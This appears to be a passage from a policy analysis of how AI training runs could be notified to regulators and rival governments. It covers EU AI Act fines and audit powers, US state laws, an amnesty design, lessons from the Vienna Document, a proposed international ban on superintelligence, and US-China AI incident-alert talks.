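Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, but it doesn't have to prove that the provider meant to evade them. The same maximum applies to a provider that gives false or incomplete information, or refuses access to a model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent for these failures, but Article 101 contains no such limit.

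A fine based on turnover has little effect on a well-funded new company with few customers. If its turnover is below €500 million, its maximum fine is €15 million, and a 10 per cent chance of detection reduces the expected fine to €1.5 million. Such a company might spend $280 million on computing for a single run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A drafter could address this by adding a third limit equal to the market price of the computing used in the unreported run.

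Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers and examine their models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask for source code, model parameters and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. The office can demand the same access as the provider's employees, and more if the evaluation requires it. It may appoint independent experts and require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what they examined. In urgent cases with a risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. A provider facing a fine has at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings.

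These powers work best once the AI Office knows which model to examine. The Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, as the European Commission announced in August, but it sends its demands for documents and access to the model's provider, which might be the company hiding a run. A cloud company's invoices would help check the provider's answers.

The office may also lack the staff to use its powers fully. Christoph describes the unit for the most advanced models as small and cites a recommendation to increase the staff supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the office says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". These suit developers who are honestly unsure how to count compute, but a developer deliberately hiding a run could use them to gain time.

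### Fines and audits in the American states

The state penalties are far smaller, and none of them punishes a failure to report a training run, because the three laws don't require such a report. They apply to other failures, such as not publishing a required document or not reporting a serious incident:

| Law | Maximum fine | Maximum first fine as a share of $20 billion turnover | Independent audit |
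|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% | No yearly audit, but the Commission can examine models |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.005% | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.005% | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.005% | Every year from 2028 |

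Illinois copied its penalties from New York, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. Both states also fine companies $1,000 a day for a missing or uncorrected disclosure statement, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). A full year of these fines comes to $365,000, less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that has to file. If a state added a duty to report training runs and kept these amounts, the fines would deter only companies with little to gain from hiding a run.

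The Illinois audits may deter avoidance more than the fines do. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and provide all the materials the audit reasonably requires. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, lists any important deviations and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and keep the full version for as long as the model is in use plus five years.

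The audit doesn't check whether the developer counted its compute correctly. A state could add this check cheaply by having the auditor compare the company's declared totals with its job records and cloud invoices. The audit would still miss a developer that had structured its work to stay below 10^26 operations, because that company would not appear to qualify as a large developer. To cover such companies, the state could require a simpler compute audit of any company with more than half the threshold amount.

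A developer can also skip the audit and pay the fine. Failing to obtain an audit is a violation, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, but the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. A company with a serious breach to hide might prefer to pay that. A penalty that grew every month until the audit began would remove this option.

### Making notice cheaper than silence

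A high fine can discourage a developer that has already missed its deadline from reporting the run. If it confesses, it may have to pay the whole $600 million, while the expected cost of staying silent is $60 million. The developer faces this incentive even if it missed the deadline through an honest counting error that its lawyers discovered later.

An amnesty changes this by replacing the fine with a small fee for developers that come forward on their own. If the fee is $5 million and the duties that follow notice cost $20 million, confessing costs $25 million, which is less than the $60 million expected cost of staying silent. An amnesty works only if the penalty for silence is serious. With a maximum fine of $1 million, staying silent would have an expected cost of only $100,000, while confessing would bring $20 million in duties even if the fee were zero.

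The amnesty should end when the authority first contacts the company or 60 days after the missed deadline, whichever comes first. If it never expired, developers could wait and file only when an investigation seemed likely. A daily late fee would keep prompt filing cheaper than late filing. *Article 101* contains no amnesty, but the Commission must take the gravity and duration of a breach into account, so a developer that reports its own mistake early has a reasonable argument for a lower fine. The Commission could publish the reduction it would normally give so that developers know to expect it.

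Lighter duties after notice reduce the gain from hiding. Few companies would risk a large fine just to avoid filing a short form, but developers also consider what the regulator may require next. If the form costs $50,000 to file and has a one-in-five chance of leading to $20 million in further duties, the expected cost of giving notice is about $4 million. A regulator could keep this cost low by telling developers in advance which findings would lead to further duties, and by quickly waiving those duties for models that turn out to be harmless.

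The remaining duties should apply whether or not the developer has given notice. Under the AI Act, they begin when a model crosses the threshold, so a provider that hides a model must still do the testing and security work and can be fined for neglecting it. If the duties began only with notice, a developer that withheld it would not yet be bound by them.

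## How far do lessons from military agreements apply to AI?

Lessons from military agreements apply more closely to governments that notify a rival of training runs than to companies that notify their own government. The Vienna Document is a political commitment without penalties, so nobody could fine Russia for understating the size of its Zapad 2017 exercise. A government that reports to a rival has about as much freedom to evade the rules as Russia had. A company that reports to its own government has far less, because a regulator can fine it for hiding a training run.

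### Two kinds of notice

| | Vienna Document | Companies reporting to a government | Governments reporting to each other about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Political commitment | Law | Political commitment, unless they sign a treaty |
| Penalty for a breach | None | Fines, and in urgent EU cases a block on sales | None, unless a treaty provides for sanctions |
| What others can see | Troops, tanks and trains | Data centres, and any records the law lets the regulator demand | Data centres, but few records |
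| Parties | More than 50 states | One regulator and perhaps a few dozen developers | Two would be enough to start |
| Who learns the secrets | Every other member, including rivals | Officials, whom the law can punish for leaks | A rival government |
| How the rules change | Every member must agree | A legislature or the European Commission decides | Both governments must agree |

The lessons about wording apply to companies almost unchanged. If a rule counts each training run separately, a developer can divide its training into smaller runs, much as separate commands let Russia divide an exercise. A developer can also present a planned extension of a run as a surprise, as easily as a military can present a planned exercise as a snap one.

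Most of the lessons about enforcement don't carry over. Inspection quotas were a bargain between states, and a regulator doesn't need to bargain with the companies it supervises. Russia could cite other states' conduct when it withheld its military data, but a developer can't refuse to file because a competitor hasn't.

AI training is harder to observe than troop movements. Satellite pictures showed the troops around Ukraine, but they can't show what a data centre is computing. An AI regulator therefore depends on records, which it can demand only from companies in its jurisdiction. A developer can train abroad, much as the Soviet Union moved its tanks beyond the Urals.

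Careful wording achieves less between governments than in domestic law, because no court will settle a dispute between two governments over what counts as one training run. The Vienna Document's procedure for asking about unusual military activity is a more useful precedent, because it didn't depend on a threshold.

A government can also report only the training runs it knows about. No US law now requires developers to tell the federal government about a large run before it ends, so US officials would have little to report to the Chinese government. Governments would therefore need domestic notification rules before they could usefully notify each other.

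The information may also reach parties its owner did not intend. Rosa-Hernández points out that if Russia left the Vienna Document altogether, Belarus could still pass on to Russia what the other members had shared. Two governments could reduce this risk by limiting an AI agreement to themselves, but it would then leave out developers in other countries.

### The failure to update the Vienna Document

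Members are supposed to reissue the Vienna Document every five years, according to Davis, but the 2011 version is still the latest. Around 2016, governments that wanted stronger rules proposed a lower notification threshold, more and stronger inspections, and a tighter procedure for demanding explanations. They also suggested independent fact-finding missions and a central database of each state's main weapons.

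A lower threshold would have required Belarus to give notice of Allied Resolve in 2022, even by its own figure of 9,000 troops. Belarus could have declared a smaller number, but that would have been even harder to believe. However, a lower threshold would not have addressed exercises held under separate commands.

Russia wanted the others to carry out the existing rules and the additions they had already agreed. After 2014, as Rosa-Hernández recounts, it would accept an update only if NATO ended its military build-ups and its "containment policy against Russia". By late 2020 it was calling for a broader arms control agreement. NATO members answered that Russia was breaking the existing rules and exploiting their loopholes.

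Both positions had some logic. Russia objected to NATO forces near its borders, and more inspections would not have moved those forces. NATO governments saw no reason to reward Russia for keeping a promise it had already made. In December 2020, 43 of the OSCE's 57 members declared that they wanted an update, but the rules required consensus.

Members had modestly extended the rules before relations collapsed. In October 2012 they agreed on notice of major military activities below the thresholds, and in July 2013 on the length of visits to air bases. Davis lists these among four changes that members put into practice as "Vienna Document Plus", a set of side decisions that never became part of the main text. Governments will evidently sometimes announce activities too small to require notice, at least when they lose little by it and nobody links the announcement to a larger quarrel.

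The AI Act has a much faster procedure. Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold of 10^25 FLOP through a delegated act. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. No single government can block the change. California's Department of Technology, by contrast, can only recommend that the legislature make changes.

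The Commission can act quickly, but in April 2026 it had still not committed to an update. It only has to decide to make one, without the veto that stood in the way in Vienna. Because it could raise the threshold as easily as lower it, the Commission should have to publish its reasons for any change and the number of models that would gain or lose coverage.

### Would better rules have made any difference?

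Military transparency may have failed simply because Russia wanted a war, which no wording would have changed. Davis comes close to this view after reviewing the wars in Georgia, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Arms control agreements could not stop governments that had decided to fight, and such governments tend to comply less and conceal their intentions. At best, the agreements gave early warning. Davis's claim about prevention is hard to dispute, since a stricter counting rule would hardly have made Russia withdraw its troops from around Ukraine.

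But if governments that plan an attack tend to hide what their armies are doing, then hiding is itself a warning. How strong a warning depends on how often they hide things when they plan no attack:

odds after the sign = odds before × (chance of the sign if an attack is planned ÷ chance of the sign if none is)

Suppose the initial chance of an attack is 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19. If Russia declares a suspiciously low troop number before every attack, but also in 90 per cent of ordinary years, a low declaration multiplies the odds by only 1.1 and raises the chance to about 5.5 per cent. If Russia refuses an inspection before 80 per cent of attacks but in only 10 per cent of ordinary years, a refusal multiplies the odds by 8 and raises the chance to about 30 per cent.

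The percentages are invented, but the pattern fits the record. Russia announced low figures for many exercises, most of which did not lead to war, so its neighbours could learn little from another low figure. Refusing an inspection was more unusual. Russia turned Latvian inspectors away in January 2022, only weeks after its own officers had inspected Latvian forces. But the pandemic made a refusal weaker evidence, because states with nothing to hide were refusing inspections too.

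Other governments drew different conclusions from the same events. Latvia's defence minister said the refusal raised suspicions that Russia was hiding the scale and purpose of its movements. On 8 February, French President Emmanuel Macron said Putin had personally assured him that Russia would not worsen the crisis. Estonian officials called Belarus's reply about Allied Resolve "insufficient", while Ukraine's defence minister saw his agreement with Belarus on mutual visits as a positive signal. The American warning of up to 190,000 troops was far stronger evidence than any unanswered question.

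Rosa-Hernández gives the Vienna Document narrower credit, for helping governments call out the build-up in public and document their suspicions in 2021 and again in 2022. Alexander Graef, writing for the European Leadership Network, thinks they could have used it better. In his view, such measures build confidence only if governments treat non-compliance as a sign of political intent and attach clear consequences to it. They often didn't, he writes, because they trusted the other side too much and their intelligence and arms control officials shared too little information.

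Better drafting would have helped most at this point. In 2017, governments could argue about whether drills in the Arctic were part of Zapad. A clearer rule would have made a breach easier to establish and given them less excuse to ignore it, though it probably wouldn't have prevented the invasion five years later.

The objection is much weaker for companies. Most developers want to sell products, and they will file a form if filing costs less than the expected fine. The objection is more serious for notice between governments. A government that expected a decisive military advantage from AI might hide its largest run even if it had agreed to report it. It might also hide a harmless run to protect its secrets, so other governments would find it hard to tell why a run had gone unreported.

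A government also has to be able to act safely on a warning. Ukraine could use a warning to prepare its defences. But a government that discovers a rival's secret training run may speed up its own, which would make both countries less safe if haste is part of the danger.

### A proposed ban on large training runs

Some researchers think notice between governments would be far too weak. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as does Rahman, whose simulation was based on their agreement's limit of 16 H100s.

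The agreement sorts new training runs by size:

| Training compute | Rule | Existing models of that size |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | – |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval in advance and monitoring | Covenant-72B, about 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban | DeepSeek-R1, about 4 × 10^24; gpt-oss-120B, about 5 × 10^24 |

Scher and colleagues propose a ban that begins at a tenth of the compute at which the EU requires a notice and a hundredth of California's threshold. They chose low figures because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Governments could negotiate different figures or change them later.

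The rule for chips is stricter than registration. Nobody could keep a cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a cluster at that limit would reach the lower threshold in

10^22 ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 40%) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days

One small unmonitored cluster would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A developer with only one could therefore carry out a run that needs approval, but would struggle to complete one that the agreement bans. Rahman simulated evasion by combining many such clusters.

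To enforce the limits, the coalition would first have to find existing chips. Scher and colleagues would use supply records, power data, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, and would track new chips from the factory. They think monitoring only new chips would not be enough, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They also reject voluntary declarations, because each government would assume the other was hiding chips. Inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips at first, until tamper-resistant technology could take over part of the monitoring.

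The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues call this "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that the chip limit can't last without it. If developers need three times less compute each year for the same result, then after three years a limit equivalent to 16 H100s would be

16 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 0.6 of an H100

A government can't station inspectors beside every chip. It could more easily monitor AI researchers, because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Officials would interview them, rely on whistleblowers, and check that approved runs used only approved methods.

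The proposal avoids two weaknesses of the Vienna Document. Breaches would have consequences, starting with diplomacy and economic sanctions and possibly escalating to action that disrupts the project. A small executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, so dozens of members could not each block a change. But either country could still block one, and the other members would have little say in rules that bound them.

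Scher and colleagues support such strict measures because they expect that superintelligence built with today's methods could wipe out humanity, and they consider even a 10 per cent chance of that unacceptable. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it, but signing did not commit them to the agreement that Scher and colleagues support.

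The agreement's drafters acknowledge its serious drawbacks. It would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, exposing sensitive information to inspectors, and hurting industry and financial markets. A government could also abuse the powers to monitor computing and track researchers. The drafters reply that a company or government in sole control of superintelligence would threaten freedom more. They also concede that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

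A ban also gives governments and companies a much stronger reason to hide a run than a reporting requirement does. The low thresholds and intrusive inspections are there because of that incentive, so a drafter who only wants to be notified of runs shouldn't copy them wholesale. For now, Scher and colleagues suggest proceeding in stages, starting with measures to build confidence and transparency between governments.

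### Talks between the United States and China

The first official talks on AI between the United States and China, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes the two-year freeze that followed. The freeze ended in May 2026, when Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to set up a new dialogue.

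In September the United States proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, as Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leading AI powers needed to be more transparent with each other. Presidents Trump and Xi approved the idea in Washington that week. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" among the results. The White House text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but uses "SI" (super intelligence), the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

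The channel covers incidents, so neither government has to announce a training run. An incident alert comes after something has gone wrong, whereas under the Vienna Document a state gives notice six weeks before an exercise. An agreement closer to the military model would have both governments declare large runs in advance, as imagined in the War on the Rocks essay, but neither has publicly proposed one.

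Even for incidents, the terms are vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving either side's models, but that the public statements don't say who will staff the channel or what will happen after an alert. Without a definition of a serious incident, each government can decide that nothing reportable has happened. With a precise threshold, a government could instead argue that an incident fell just below it. The Vienna Document at least combined thresholds with a right to ask about anything unusual.

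Chip export controls could stall these talks, as NATO's deployments stalled the updating of the Vienna Document. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the United States kept export controls out of its September proposal. The Carnegie Endowment argues that Washington should reject any deal that trades easier access to chips for Chinese safety commitments. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would also leave out open-source policy and access to American models. They favour a modest exchange of technical practices over an arms-control-style deal.

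Keeping the agenda narrow makes agreement easier, but it removes what China wanted most in 2024. AI and trade also aren't fully separate in practice. The first AI dialogue took place within US-China trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt it.

Trump's support is limited. He accepted the alert channel but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report. In Shenzhen on 19 November he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Xi may be sincere, but China also has less to lose from common limits because it is behind.

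Both governments also have to decide who would do the work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither has a body clearly in charge of judging the risks of the most advanced models. An American executive order of June 2026 began a classified evaluation process focused on cybersecurity, but developers take part voluntarily. In China, many ministries, security services and technical networks share responsibility for the subject. An alert sent to the wrong office could wait for days while officials worked out who should answer it.

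AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that, after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That agreement creates no duty to notify. His earlier plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release comes closer to creating one, because officials who compare testing methods could later tell each other when a new model is due for testing.
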